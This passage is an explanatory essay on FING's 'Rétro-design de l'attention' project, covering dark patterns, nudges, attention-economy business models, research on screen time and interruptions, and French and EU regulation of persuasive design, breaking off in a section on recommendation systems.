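# Hubert Guillaud and FING's "Rétro-design de l'attention" project on persuasive technology

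## The project and the ideas it started from

"Rétro-design de l'attention" (roughly, "reverse design of attention") was a French project on persuasive technology, meaning computers, websites and apps designed to change what people think or do. The Fondation Internet Nouvelle Génération (FING), an association that studied the future of digital technology, ran it in the late 2010s. FING wanted to understand how digital services exploit their users' attention and to imagine designs that would respect users more. The results appeared in four articles in InternetActu, an online magazine whose long-time editor-in-chief was the journalist Hubert Guillaud.

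### FING, InternetActu and Hubert Guillaud

A team of entrepreneurs and experts created FING in 2000. In its English-language brochure, *The Next Generation Internet Foundation*, FING described its purpose as detecting, fostering and promoting innovation in digital services and their uses. In later programmes, it explored ways to give people control over their personal data (MesInfos) and to make algorithmic systems easier to understand and question (NosSystèmes). FING also regularly ran a collaborative foresight exercise called "Questions numériques".

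By the end of the 2010s, the association had grown more critical of the industry it had set out to encourage. In the 2018–2019 round of the exercise, titled #RESET, it asked participants what kind of digital technology they wanted. The resulting volume, *Questions Numériques* (2020), usually called the #RESET report, described a tension between critics who have no means of changing anything and practitioners who act without listening to them. FING thought the split was less simple than it looked, because many of the designers and engineers it worked with wanted to change course themselves. Its president, Philippe Lemoine, accordingly wrote in the association's *Rapport Moral 2019* (2019) that besides exploring and evaluating innovations, FING now meant to help shift the balance of power towards a digital future that people had chosen. The attention project dates from these years.

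InternetActu was FING's publication, which the Dutch cultural organisation Mediamatic called the foundation's "web media" in its profile *Hubert Guillaud*. Guillaud edited the magazine and also headed FING's "veille", its monitoring of new developments, as FING (2020) noted in its annual report. The report included that year's 27 InternetActu articles among the association's publications. A partnership with the website of the newspaper Le Monde, which FING announced in *InternetActu signe un partenariat avec LeMonde.fr* (2009), gave the magazine a way to reach readers outside the association.

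Much of InternetActu's work was reading other people's research for a French public. In the bibliographies of the #RESET report, FING refers readers to the magazine's articles on Ben Green's book about smart cities, Jen Schradie's study of digital activism, and Tarleton Gillespie's book about content moderation, which had no French translation. The attention project ended in InternetActu articles, so its arguments appeared in FING's usual channel, alongside regular coverage of academic criticism.

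### From a design course to four articles

Before it became a series, the project was a course that FING organised in April 2018 at ENSCI, a design school in Paris, under the title "Retro-design de l'attention". Designers Éthiques, an association that campaigns for responsible digital design, listed the event in its *Rapport d'activité* (2018). Two of its members gave a talk on responsibility in digital design and held a discussion with the students, before an audience of 20. The entry names FING as organiser but does not describe what the students analysed or made.

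In the same month, eight people met at FING's premises in Paris for a workshop on good practice in the design of attention. Designers Éthiques says it organised the workshop, which was held for the student thesis of one of its members, Lénaïc Faure. FING was therefore in touch with designers working on the same problem, but the workshop may not have been part of FING's project.

Publication came later. The article "Dépasser le temps" carries the date 15 January 2019 in its web address, to which an interview with Guillaud, Souveraine Tech's *Tous les rouages du numérique* (2022), provides a link. That is nine months after the course. It is also the month in which FING launched #RESET with an op-ed in Le Monde, a text that more than 1,300 people had signed by early July. A year later, in January 2020, FING entered the project in the #RESET report as its own proposal in the chapter on a "protective"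 digital world, the chapter in which it also explains how platforms capture attention. The entry lists four texts:

- an introduction, "Retro Design de l'attention : c'est compliqué !" ("it's complicated!")
- part one, "Dépasser le temps" ("getting beyond time")
- part two, "Une responsabilité sans responsabilisation" (roughly, "responsibility without anyone being made to take it")
- part three, "Les limites, les angles morts et autres propositions" ("limits, blind spots and other proposals")

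FING's stated aim is to understand how the exploitation of attention comes about and to imagine answers that show users more respect. It adds that the articles incorporate the results. The entry gives no author for any of them, no dates and no partners. Guillaud's position as editor does not establish that he wrote the whole series, so it is safest to describe the project as FING's. The environment agency ADEME, the postal group La Poste, the telecoms company Orange and the insurer MAIF were among the bodies that supported the publication of the #RESET report, but the entry does not connect them with the attention project in particular.

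### Persuasion, nudges and dark patterns

The project took up a debate that already had a vocabulary, much of it American, and several of its terms overlap.

The broadest is the attention economy, the business of winning people's attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. Discussions of it usually start from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Broadbent and Lobet-Maris (2015) argue that when information is abundant and attention scarce, value for businesses no longer lies in the information but in an environment that can draw the most people for the longest time. The French digital council CNNum, in its booklet *Economie de l'attention* (2023), extends the term to cover paid subscriptions, commissions and direct sales as well as free services funded by targeted advertising. In its view, firms using any of these models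 collect data to personalise their services and so prolong their use.

B.J. Fogg, who directed the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University, coined the word "captology" from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies" to name a field that covers research on persuasive computers, their design and their applications. He opens his book *Persuasive Technology* by asking whether a computer can get someone to stop smoking, buy insurance or join the army, examples which show that the word implies little about whether the ends are good or bad. Fogg also explains why a computer might persuade better than a person can. It persists where a human would tire or give up, lets people remain anonymous, and can store and process huge volumes of data. It also has an advantage over older media such as television because it is interactive and can adjust its approach to what the user does.

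Persuasive design is design meant to steer users towards a particular behaviour, whether or not it deceives them. CNNum treats it as the way services with the business models above seek the attention they need to make money, through buttons, alerts and menus.

A nudge, a narrower idea that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008, is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. A canteen can therefore nudge people towards fruit by putting it at eye level, but not by banning cake.

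A dark pattern is an interface that tricks or pushes users into choices they would not otherwise have made. *Pay Attention* (2024), a paper that calls for regulation of the attention market, gives the example of an app where users accept notifications in one go, almost without noticing, but must follow a longer and less intuitive series of steps to turn them off.

A newspaper's website might offer a reader a free trial that turns into a subscription at €10 a month. The site shows a banner with the price and a reminder that the trial ends on Friday, with "continue" and "cancel" side by side in the same size. This reminder is persuasive design, since the publisher wants the reader to act, and it is also a nudge. It works by giving the reader accurate information at a useful moment.

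Now suppose the reader continues and the page has preselected the monthly plan instead of the annual one. This default works through inertia, because most people leave a setting as they find it. It is still a nudge because the annual plan is one click away and the default protects anyone who clicks through without thinking from a year's bill.

Further down, a box for a games supplement at €3 a month comes already ticked. It works exactly like the helpful default, and the reader can undo it just as quickly, so it would still pass as a nudge if free choice were the only test. It is a dark pattern because many readers who leave the tick in place would never have put it there, and the publisher gains from their oversight. Nobody can tell this from the page alone, so the publisher would have to show half its visitors an empty box and compare the results. If 5 per cent tick the empty box while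 60 per cent leave the ticked one alone, most of the sales come from the default rather than from a wish for games.

The cancel button is three menus deep under "account preferences", and leaving takes ten minutes, although joining took one click. The design puts obstacles in the reader's way instead of relying on inertia, so it doesn't meet the definition of a nudge. It closely matches the notifications example, where getting in was also quicker than getting out.

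All four devices would interest a captologist. The term "attention economy", however, describes how a firm earns its money. Under the usual definition, this newspaper is not part of the attention economy as long as it sells articles to readers rather than selling their attention to advertisers. Under CNNum's definition, it may be if it also gathers data to keep subscribers reading longer.

Definitions of the dark pattern differ too. A researcher interviewed by Sorbonne University, who wants dark patterns banned, describes them as design that steers users' choices against their interests. *Pay Attention* describes them as design that leads users to decisions they would not otherwise take. The two definitions usually cover the same designs, but only the second covers one that moves inattentive readers to a cheaper tariff they would not have picked, which serves their interests but bypasses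 their judgement. Whether someone objects to that design depends on whether they oppose manipulation as such or are worried mainly about harm.

### Working back from a finished interface

The word "rétro-design" is formed like "rétro-ingénierie", the French for reverse engineering, in which an engineer without plans takes a finished machine apart to learn how it works. By analogy, a rétro-designer would start from a finished interface and work back to the choices and intentions behind it. FING doesn't define the term in its entry on the project, but this reading fits the stated aim, which puts understanding before invention. It also fits the argument of the January 2019 op-ed, whose first signatories included FING's founder, its president and its general delegate. They wrote that people had slipped into fatalism by constantly talking about the "impacts" of digital technology, and had forgotten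 that the design of these systems involved choices and intentions. Elsewhere in the #RESET report, FING asks who designs digital products, how, and why.

The method is attractive because it shows people that somebody chose the designs they put up with. A student who asks why the games box was already ticked has to consider that someone at the newspaper could have left it empty. The student can then easily move on to redrawing the page.

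It is weakest at explaining why an interface was designed as it was. On the imaginary subscription page, the helpful default and the ticked box are the same few lines of code. An analyst can work out what each of them does and who profits, but needs interviews or internal documents to establish whether a designer meant to catch people out, copied a template or followed an order from the sales department. Lawmakers have worked around this difficulty in the Californian privacy rule that *Pay Attention* cites, under which a company's intent is one factor to consider but does not decide whether an interface is a dark pattern. The effect on users can therefore be enough for a regulator. Intentions still matter to designers who want to build something better, because they will shape the next version of the page.

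Guillaud discussed these subjects under his own name in his April 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech. The interview came three years after "Dépasser le temps", so it shows where he stood after the project began but not what he had argued before. He said that technology is never neutral and is a tool in the service of ideologies. This goes further than the 2019 op-ed, whose signatories found choices in the design of digital systems, because Guillaud finds a political programme there, which he identifies as a more radical capitalism.

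He also traces the capture of attention back to long before the smartphone. Following the American law professor Tim Wu, he describes a cycle in which a new format succeeds quickly, then provokes resistance and regulation, which lead to new techniques. When television viewers got the remote control and the video recorder, for example, the industry responded with ad-free subscription channels and increasingly fast editing. If Wu is right, no single reform of interfaces will end this cycle.

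In the same answer, Guillaud gives TikTok's endless feed as an example of the dark patterns that digital services use to capture attention. This is a loose use of the term, because an endless feed contains no false statement, pre-ticked box or hidden button, and the viewer can close the app at any moment. But the designers have removed the end of the page, where a viewer would have had to decide whether to go on. Whether that amounts to a push depends on what viewers would have done if the page had ended, and they never find out because the feed doesn't end.

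## Attention, and why time spent is a poor measure of it

### How services capture attention

FING gives a commercial explanation for the endless feed in the "protective" chapter of the #RESET report. Platforms depend mainly on advertising, so every second of "temps de cerveau disponible" ("available brain time") is worth money to them. French readers would have recognised the phrase from 2004, when Patrick Le Lay, then head of the television channel TF1, used it to describe what his channel sold to Coca-Cola.

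FING argues that because advertisers pay for attention, platforms build their networks to spread information on a massive scale and produce engagement, whatever the content. They do this by stirring emotion, which makes people more likely to like or share what they see. Users' behaviour also produces data, which platforms use to personalise the advertising. In FING's account, this explains the pop-ups, the cascades of notifications, the race for likes and the constant prompts to react. FING adds that everyone believes they are immune to such manipulation.

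Chardon-Boucaud (2025) explains in *L'économie de l'attention à l'ère du numérique*, a French Treasury paper, that people who stay longer on a platform see more advertisements, so each extra second brings in money. There is a limit, because people who see the same brand too often may get annoyed and stop buying it.

FING does not sufficiently explain the step from attention to reactions. A like takes a fraction of a second, and an advertiser gains little from it directly. It is useful to the platform because it reveals a taste, gives the person who posted a reason to come back, and may trigger a notification on someone else's phone. A service can also hold people for hours without asking them to react, as television did. A designer who increases the time people spend will therefore not necessarily increase their reactions, or vice versa.

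FING is also vague about the emotions involved. It writes that algorithms pick out comforting content, while the entrepreneur Tariq Krim, interviewed in the same chapter, thinks people react most to what shocks them. Both may be right about different people or different moments. The researcher Tommaso Venturini, whom FING also quotes, argues that people tire quickly on social media and that short-lived subjects keep pulling them away from any lasting conversation. Counting the hours people spend there would not reveal this problem, because it concerns how their attention moves.

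### Forty minutes on one app

The title "Dépasser le temps" suggests that FING wanted to look past the hours people spend online. The #RESET report is less settled on this point. It proposes measuring "digital obesity", a metaphor that suggests the harm lies in the quantity, though quantity alone isn't enough to measure it.

Two people each spend 40 minutes on the same app one evening. Amina has arranged a video call with her grandmother, and she closes the app after they say goodbye. Paul is reading a novel when his phone buzzes with a notification that someone he barely knows has posted a photo. He looks at the photo for five seconds, then scrolls for the rest of the 40 minutes.

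A screen-time dashboard would show the same figure for both. The company that runs the app would see a difference, because Paul has scrolled past dozens of advertisements and Amina has seen none. In *L'économie de l'attention*, Kessous, Mellet and Zouinar (2010) use a distinction from the management writers Thomas Davenport and John Beck. Attention is captive when something forces itself on a person and voluntary when the person directs it deliberately. Amina's attention is voluntary throughout. Paul's starts out captive, but after the first few seconds it is harder to classify, since nobody is making him scroll.

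Several other measurements would help to tell the two evenings apart. The easiest is interruption, meaning whether the app or the user started the session and what the user was doing before. Intention is harder to measure because users have to be asked about it. Researchers could ask a sample of users what they came for as they opened the app, then compare the answers with what they did. To measure regret, researchers would have to ask another question, preferably the next morning, when the pleasure or irritation has worn off.

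Researchers can test how easy a feed is to leave without surveying its users. They could make the feed stop after ten minutes for half the users, show them a button to continue, and count how many press it. This would at least partly answer the question that TikTok's endless feed leaves open.

Each of these measurements can mislead by itself. If Amina's grandmother had rung unannounced, the call would count as an interruption, though a welcome one. Paul might have opened the app on purpose after a bad day and regretted nothing. Amina might regret her call because she and her grandmother quarrelled, not because of the app. The case against a design is strong when all the measurements show a problem: the app interrupted people, they had not meant to stay, most of them stopped as soon as they got the chance, and the others regretted it the next day.

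Better measurement also carries a risk, because a company that knew why each user opened its app could use that information to sell more advertising. In its 2023 booklet, CNNum quotes Marion Thain, director of the Centre for Attention Studies at King's College London, who thinks that what is new about digital technology is the growing capacity to monitor where individuals direct their attention. Studies by outside researchers working with volunteers would be safer than permanent logging by the platform.

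Time spent also has advantages as a measure, because minutes are easy to count and compare. Chardon-Boucaud points out that people have a limited number of waking hours and that two firms cannot hold the same person's attention at once. If Paul scrolls for 40 minutes past his bedtime, he loses that much sleep whether or not he enjoyed the scrolling.

### Citton's ecology and Boullier's regimes

The discussion so far has treated attention as something that one person owns and spends, which is the usual reading of Simon's remark about scarcity. Kessous and colleagues show that this reading has led designers who draw on cognitive science to try to protect attention from waste, while marketers try to extract value from it. In his history of how people have measured attention, the sociologist Dominique Boullier gives Apple's 1984 Macintosh as an early example of the first approach. Its graphical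 interface spared users the mental work of translating every action into a typed command.

Yves Citton, a literary scholar whom FING cites, discusses attention as collective in the synopsis of his book *Pour une écologie de l'attention* (Citton, 2013). He also examines the assumption that attention is a limited resource measurable in uniform units. People notice what others around them are noticing, and the media strongly influence what that is. Citton also writes about joint attention, in which people attend to one another and adjust as they go. Amina does this when she sees that her grandmother is tired and changes the subject. "Ecology" here means studying the surroundings in which people pay attention as well as how each person uses it.

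The surroundings matter because of an arms race that Kessous and colleagues describe, following the economist Josef Falkinger. Each firm strengthens its signals so that consumers will notice them. When every firm does this, the overall noise increases, and they all have to strengthen their signals again. Paul can manage his own time carefully, but he can't reduce the noise around him.

FING uses Citton's phrase "ecology of attention" more narrowly than he does. It wants platforms to "take care of our brains" and so move from an economy of attention to an ecology of attention. Its concern is still for individual users, whereas if it followed Citton's approach it would also ask what a whole public is looking at and who chose it. FING does temper its alarm with one of his cautions, that people felt overwhelmed by information long before the web and that choosing what to attend to is part of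 human life.

Boullier, who also wrote an op-ed on "media warming" for InternetActu, divides attention into kinds he calls regimes. *Les industries de l'attention* (Boullier, 2009) names loyalty, alert and immersion. Loyalty lasts a long time at low intensity, like the habit of reading the same newspaper every morning. An alert is short and intense, while immersion, typical of video games, is both long and intense. *Designing Envelopes for Attention Policies* (Boullier, 2019) also lists projection, which is roughly the attention of someone who interprets a situation through a frame they bring to it.

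Paul's evening begins with an alert and drifts towards immersion. Forty one-minute notifications would have taken the same total time, but they would have kept him from getting through a page of his novel. Alerts and immersion also need different remedies, since switching off notifications would protect Paul from alerts but would not help a player who cannot put down a game. Boullier thinks media designers are designing "envelopes", surroundings that should make a public's shared states of mind livable. His view here is close to Citton's.

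Neither Citton nor Boullier offers a unit to replace the minute for measuring attention. Boullier comes closer, because his regimes of attention differ in duration and intensity, and a researcher could try to measure both. Citton better explains why the problem isn't simply one of self-control.

### The 15 minutes

FING opens its chapter with the claim that after an interruption, such as a notification or a sudden urge to scroll through Twitter, the prefrontal cortex takes 15 minutes on average to concentrate again on the original aim. FING gives no source for this, and the French verb is in the conditional, which journalists use for information they have not confirmed.

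A likely origin is Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz's *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), although FING does not cite it. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. When an alert drew people away from a task, they spent nearly ten minutes on the switch and another 10 to 15 minutes before returning to focused work on the task. If this is the source, the prefrontal cortex is an embellishment, since Iqbal and Horvitz did not measure brain activity. A late return also doesn't prove that someone was struggling to concentrate, because a person who answers one email may decide to answer three more.

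The figure does not come from the study of interruption in FING's bibliography, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008) by Gloria Mark, Daniel Gudith and Ulrich Klocke. They asked 48 university students to deal with a set of emails, with and without interruptions by phone and instant message. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, the task took nearly 23 minutes without them and between 20 and 21 minutes with them. The quality of the work was the same, but the students reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort when they were interrupted.

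This supports FING's view that interruptions are harmful, but not its 15-minute figure. It is also a stronger reason than that figure to measure more than time, because by time alone the interruptions would look like an improvement. The experiment was short and the task fairly simple, so it doesn't show that people could keep up that pace all day.

Chardon-Boucaud also cites research that found slower performance, and mistakes when people resume a task, as well as two studies which suggest that a phone may distract people just by lying on the table. The Treasury paper estimates that the attention economy already costs France about 0.6 points of GDP through lost working time and poorer mental health. By 2060, damage to cognitive abilities could cost a further 1.4 to 2.3 points. Chardon-Boucaud advises caution with these figures. The 2060 estimate needs more caution because it assumes that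 harm done to children now will still reduce their productivity decades later.

### Screen time and well-being

FING's bibliography also includes *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They used three large surveys from Britain and the United States, covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can combine survey questions and allow for other factors in thousands of defensible ways, and those who choose only one analysis may find what they expected. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a very large number of analyses and looked at the full range of results. Adolescents who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but the link with regularly eating potatoes was almost as strong, and differences in technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being.

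The finding gives little support to general alarm about hours of use. It is less reassuring about particular designs, because the surveys mostly recorded how much people said they used technology, which puts Amina and Paul in the same group. A tiny average could mean that screens hardly matter, or that good and bad uses cancel each other out.

Yunyu Xiao and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories* (2025). They followed 4,285 American children from the age of about ten and recorded their screen time separately from signs of addictive use, such as being unable to stop or feeling distressed without the device. Children whose addictive use of social media increased over the years had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.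 Since the researchers only observed the children, some may have turned to their phones because they were already unhappy.

In England, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester (2026) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. They found no evidence that heavier use of social media or more frequent gaming led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. This agrees with Orben and Przybylski on the amount of use, and it draws on repeated surveys of the same pupils rather than a single survey.

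Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 iPhone users to block mobile internet for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Their sustained attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, while their daily phone use fell by about half. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Participants also all knew what they were giving up, so their expectations may have influenced how they said they felt.

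Of these results, this one gives FING the most support on attention itself. But it doesn't show that fewer minutes made the difference, because the block also removed most of the notifications and feeds. With the block on, Paul would probably have kept reading his novel, and Amina could still have phoned her grandmother.

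## Who is responsible for persuasive design

Paul could have blocked the internet on his phone before he opened his novel, or the company that runs the app could have decided not to interrupt him with a photo from someone he barely knows. The title of FING's second article, "Une responsabilité sans responsabilisation", raises the question of who should have acted. French politicians often use the word "responsabilisation" when they want individuals to change their habits. The title could refer to companies that cause harm without having to answer for it, or to users who are blamed but lack the means to act.

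In the #RESET report, FING lists this article and the third part of the series by title only. FING takes a position on responsibility in the surrounding chapter, but that chapter is a collective text and does not summarize the articles.

### Users and screen-time tools

FING gives the example of the tools that Google, Apple and Facebook offer for measuring and limiting time spent on their services. It dates them to the summer of 2019, but Google announced Digital Wellbeing in May 2018, Apple announced Screen Time that June, and Facebook followed with its own dashboard in August. FING accepts that the tools met a new need, but objects that they leave users to adapt to the toxic effects of platforms, when it would be simpler for platforms to take care of users' brains.

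There is a good case for leaving the decision to users. Only Amina knows that her 40 minutes were well spent, and a company that cut everyone off after half an hour would have ended her call. Adults may also reasonably choose to scroll all evening.

CNNum, however, argues in its 2023 booklet that people should not feel too guilty about their screen time, because very powerful companies set up the mechanisms that keep them there without telling them. A dashboard does little about that power. It shows Paul that he spent 40 minutes on the app, but the next notification still arrives. If he sets a limit when he is calm, he can dismiss it with a tap or two after a bad day. Most of the volunteers who agreed to block mobile internet for Castelo and colleagues did not keep the block on throughout.

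Facebook's dashboard also had a shortcut for muting notifications, which would have spared Paul the interruption if he had found it. Facebook could instead have muted minor notifications by default and let people turn them back on. Users would have had the same options, but most would not have had to do anything. This is probably the most practical way to meet FING's demand, because Facebook would not have to judge how anyone should spend an evening. But the company would lose some advertising revenue. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so it risks much less by offering a timer.

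### Designers

The designers of an interface are the first people who could be held responsible for its effects. Tariq Krim told FING that a software developer is a bit like a god, with the power to lead users in one direction or another. In AFP's *The mind distracted* (2019), Lénaïc Faure, the designer whose thesis workshop took place at FING's premises, says that companies introduced autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, to keep people on their platforms, and that it was no design "accident".

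Designers Éthiques started by asking why the same design methods lead to a beneficial service in one case and a harmful one in another, according to its 2018 activity report. The association hypothesized that designers have different values, or that their surroundings test those values.

In a large company, the designer's surroundings probably matter more. Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term "dark pattern", told AFP that designers can have a little impact, but that the company's strategy limits it. Designers Éthiques says on its page *Persuasive design* that designers have no time to research new components, so they tend to copy the ones they see, usually in the products of the American technology giants. A designer who copies an endless feed may therefore never have thought about what it does to people.

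Tristan Harris worked on design ethics at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation that campaigns for technology that respects its users. FING cites him as one of the people who reached the same diagnosis before it did. According to FING, the Center offers a "Time Well Spent" label to services that are careful with attention. It also helps companies give up designs that exploit the fear of missing out, the need for recognition or constant alerts.

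A label gives designers something to show their managers, but companies can ignore it. The slogan was also easy to borrow. When Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to Facebook's news feed in January 2018, he said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent."

*Tristan Harris et le marais de l'éthique numérique*, published on the French site Puissance et raison, criticises Harris's ethics as too boldly focused on good and evil. It argues for what it calls a more modest "disclosive ethics", which tries to reveal the values hidden in a technology. A rétro-designer does something similar with a finished page. This approach is also fairer to designers who copied a harmful component without meaning harm, though it gives them less reason to refuse to copy another.

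### Faure's test and autoplay

Faure developed a method for analysing the design of attention as a student thesis at ENS de Lyon between January and September 2018. Besides the April workshop at FING, a workshop in Lyon that month had 25 participants. Designers Éthiques put the project's budget at about €200 and called it the association's first concrete project. It lists Faure, Karl Pineau, other members and people from ENS as those involved, but not FING, so the evidence shows only that FING hosted a workshop. In November 2018, two members of the association presented the method to about 60 people in Brussels, according to its next activity report.

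Faure told AFP that the main criterion for a responsible design is that the developer's objective largely matches the user's and amounts to delivering information in a straightforward way. By this criterion, a design that manipulates users or directs them towards something they did not ask for is irresponsible.

Suppose Paul opens YouTube to find out how to replace a tap washer. To apply the test, an assessor first writes down Paul's aim, which is to watch one four-minute video, and then the company's, which in Faure's account is to show him advertisements and learn more about his tastes. The two aims are compatible while the video plays. When it ends, Paul has what he came for, but the company earns more if he stays. Autoplay fails the test because it then starts a video about bathroom renovation that he did not ask for.

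Paul's aims and YouTube's differ once the video ends, so that is where the design could change. YouTube could stop there and show the next video as a still picture with a play button, so that Paul would watch it only if he chose to.

The result is less clear if Amina is watching a series on Netflix. At nine o'clock she wants the next episode, and autoplay saves her from reaching for the remote. At midnight she still wants it, but she also wants to get up for work. The test doesn't determine which aim should count. Autoplay easily passes the test if she has put on a playlist for a dinner party, because she wants the music to continue without her.

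An assessor therefore can't give autoplay the same verdict on every service. They need to know what people came for, perhaps by asking them as they open the app. The idea of straightforward information also fits a repair video better than entertainment, where people often enjoy being surprised.

In 2021, Pineau and Aurélia Fabre created for Designers Éthiques a "captology matrix", a spreadsheet that assesses how persuasive a website or app is. According to the association, it weights a list of criteria and combines them into a grade from A to G. A manager can quickly understand the grade and compare it with a competitor's. But the grade doesn't show whether a particular feature helped Amina or kept her up. Faure's criterion at least requires the assessor to ask that question.

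### Companies and their business models

Companies decide what their designers build, hold the data on how people react, and receive the income. Guillaud thinks the income explains a lot. When Souveraine Tech asked him in 2022 what the world was chasing with all its new tools, he answered "money, always". CNNum's *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît* also points to business models that turn attention into money.

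Companies' best defence is that they have to compete. A social network that muted its notifications might lose some of its users' time to a rival that did not. Falkinger described this arms race, which puts any one firm that holds back at a disadvantage. Competition is a weaker excuse for deception, such as hiding a cancel button three menus deep.

FING wants a web whose business model depends less on attention, and its example is Wikipedia. The encyclopedia belongs to a private foundation, but it is non-profit, volunteers write it together, and its content is managed transparently. It sells no advertising, so it earns nothing directly when a reader reads more articles than planned.

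To encourage more services of this kind, FING suggests courses that lead to a qualification in using collaborative platforms, and a European label, "coop.eu", to identify them. It also proposes a status like that of France's volunteer firefighters, so that people could have time set aside for contributing. These measures could produce good alternatives, but they would not change how existing platforms make money. An encyclopedia also can't replace a social network, where Paul stays because the people he knows are there. Le Plus Important's *D'une économie de l'attention à une culture de l'attention* (2021) proposes a right to interoperability, which would let people on different networks communicate, so Paul could leave the app without losing his contacts.

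Removing advertising would not be enough. Netflix introduced autoplay when it made its money from subscriptions, and a subscriber who watches more is presumably less likely to cancel. Wikipedia's readers are protected because the encyclopedia has no advertisers to satisfy or subscribers to keep.

A tax would leave the business model in place but make it less profitable. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) describe attention as a common good at risk of overexploitation and propose a Pigouvian tax on capturing it. A Pigouvian tax makes a business pay for the harm it causes others. Suppose ten more minutes of a user's scrolling earn a platform two cents and cause three cents' worth of harm in lost sleep and poor work the next day. With a three-cent tax, the platform would lose a cent by keeping the user there.

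The three-cent figure is hard to determine because the harm varies from person to person. A tax on every minute would also apply to Amina's call to her grandmother. A tax on each advertisement shown would not apply to the call, but it would also miss Netflix subscribers' late-night viewing.

### Teaching and public health

FING recommends education even if the business model proves too complex to change. It wants compulsory classes on digital culture in French secondary schools, including media literacy, the ethics of algorithms and cognitive science. Pupils would learn how their tools work and set their own rules of "digital hygiene".

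A pupil who understands why a feed is endless may be quicker to close it. FING says everyone believes that manipulation works only on other people, and classes could also correct that belief. But the feed would stay the same, and most of its users are no longer in school. The proposal also fits poorly with FING's criticism of screen-time tools, because it too asks users to adapt.

FING also wants to treat information overload as a public health issue. It would measure "digital obesity" and people's distance from addictive systems, and run programmes explaining how the attention economy creates dependence. It would also devise a business model that does not rely on addiction, which is the only one of these proposals that would change what companies do.

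Public health policy can go further than advice. Governments have reduced smoking with taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings as well as leaflets, and the equivalent for persuasive technology would be to limit particular designs. Policymakers would first need to measure addictive use, because that, not hours, was the warning sign in the study by Xiao and colleagues. A programme that counted only hours could worry parents whose children are fine and miss some children who need help.

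### The state

FING is cautious about relying on the law. Its January 2019 op-ed argued that regulating digital technology as it stands is not enough and condemns most of society to inertia. In the #RESET chapter on innovation, FING says those in power should step in and regulate if innovators and investors fail to work towards a desirable digital future.

Waiting for companies to act is a problem because each has a reason to let its competitors go first. A law can bind them all on the same day, but it can also be too broad. A ban on autoplay would stop Amina's dinner music as well as Paul's bathroom video. Annie Blandin noted in *Overexposure to screens and regulations of digital technology* (2019) that several rules and recommendations for reducing screen time already existed.

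France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published its report *La forme des choix* ("the shape of choices") in January 2019, the same month as "Dépasser le temps". The report examined how design influences people's decisions about their personal data, and argued that regulators should look at interfaces as well as legal texts. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then head of the CNIL, said that month that design could be a defence against turning individuals into "playthings", AFP reported. Because the CNIL's powers cover personal data, it can act against a consent banner that takes a minute to refuse, which is Brignull's example, but not against a feed merely because it wastes an evening.

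The European Union went further with Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article mentions making one choice more prominent, repeating a request the user has already answered, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

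But it has large gaps. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and it binds only online platforms, which share content or offers from their users with the public. It therefore does not cover the newspaper with the ticked box for a games supplement. Under older consumer law, though, EU customers have been able since 2014 to reclaim an extra payment that a trader obtained through a pre-ticked box. YouTube is an online platform, but Netflix, which offers its own catalogue, is not. Even YouTube could argue that autoplay does not impair a decision, since the viewer can press stop.

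Another part of the act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In a preliminary finding in February 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok had broken this duty with an addictive design that included endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which is close to FING's view that such tools leave too much to users. The finding was not final, and TikTok had the right to contest it.

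There is no evidence that FING's project influenced any of these measures. Designers Éthiques had closer contact with the authorities. In its report for 2018 to 2020, the association says that the CNIL had long supported it and that public bodies, including CNNum, usually approached it for its expertise. FING was one of about 30 organisations at two networking meetings that the association helped organise in 2019. This shows that the two groups knew each other, but not that FING's articles reached a regulator.

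The Commission plans to address more of these designs in a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and other unfair online practices. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, so the act will not bind companies for some time. The act could cover services such as Netflix that Article 25 leaves out. For now, Amina has to turn off autoplay in her account settings if she wants the series to stop after one episode.

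## From persuasive interfaces to recommendation systems

Turning off autoplay would stop the series from continuing automatically, but Netflix would still use a recommendation system to choose which titles Amina sees first the next evening. A recommendation system is software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will react. A rétro-designer would find this harder to analyze than a ticked box, because the page shows the order of the titles but not which ones the software left out, or why.

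### Filter bubbles and microtargeting

In the "protective" chapter of the #RESET report, FING argues that platforms sort content to provoke reactions, and also fit their networks so closely to users' beliefs that the information people receive probably already suits their view of the world. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief, then strengthens that view. FING uses the term "filter bubbles", which the American activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011.

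A review in Métropolitiques of *Toxic Data*, a book by the researcher David Chavalarias, adds a social mechanism. Platforms show people more of what they have liked and offer the same content to their contacts. A user's feed can therefore narrow because of what friends like, even if the user clicks on nothing.

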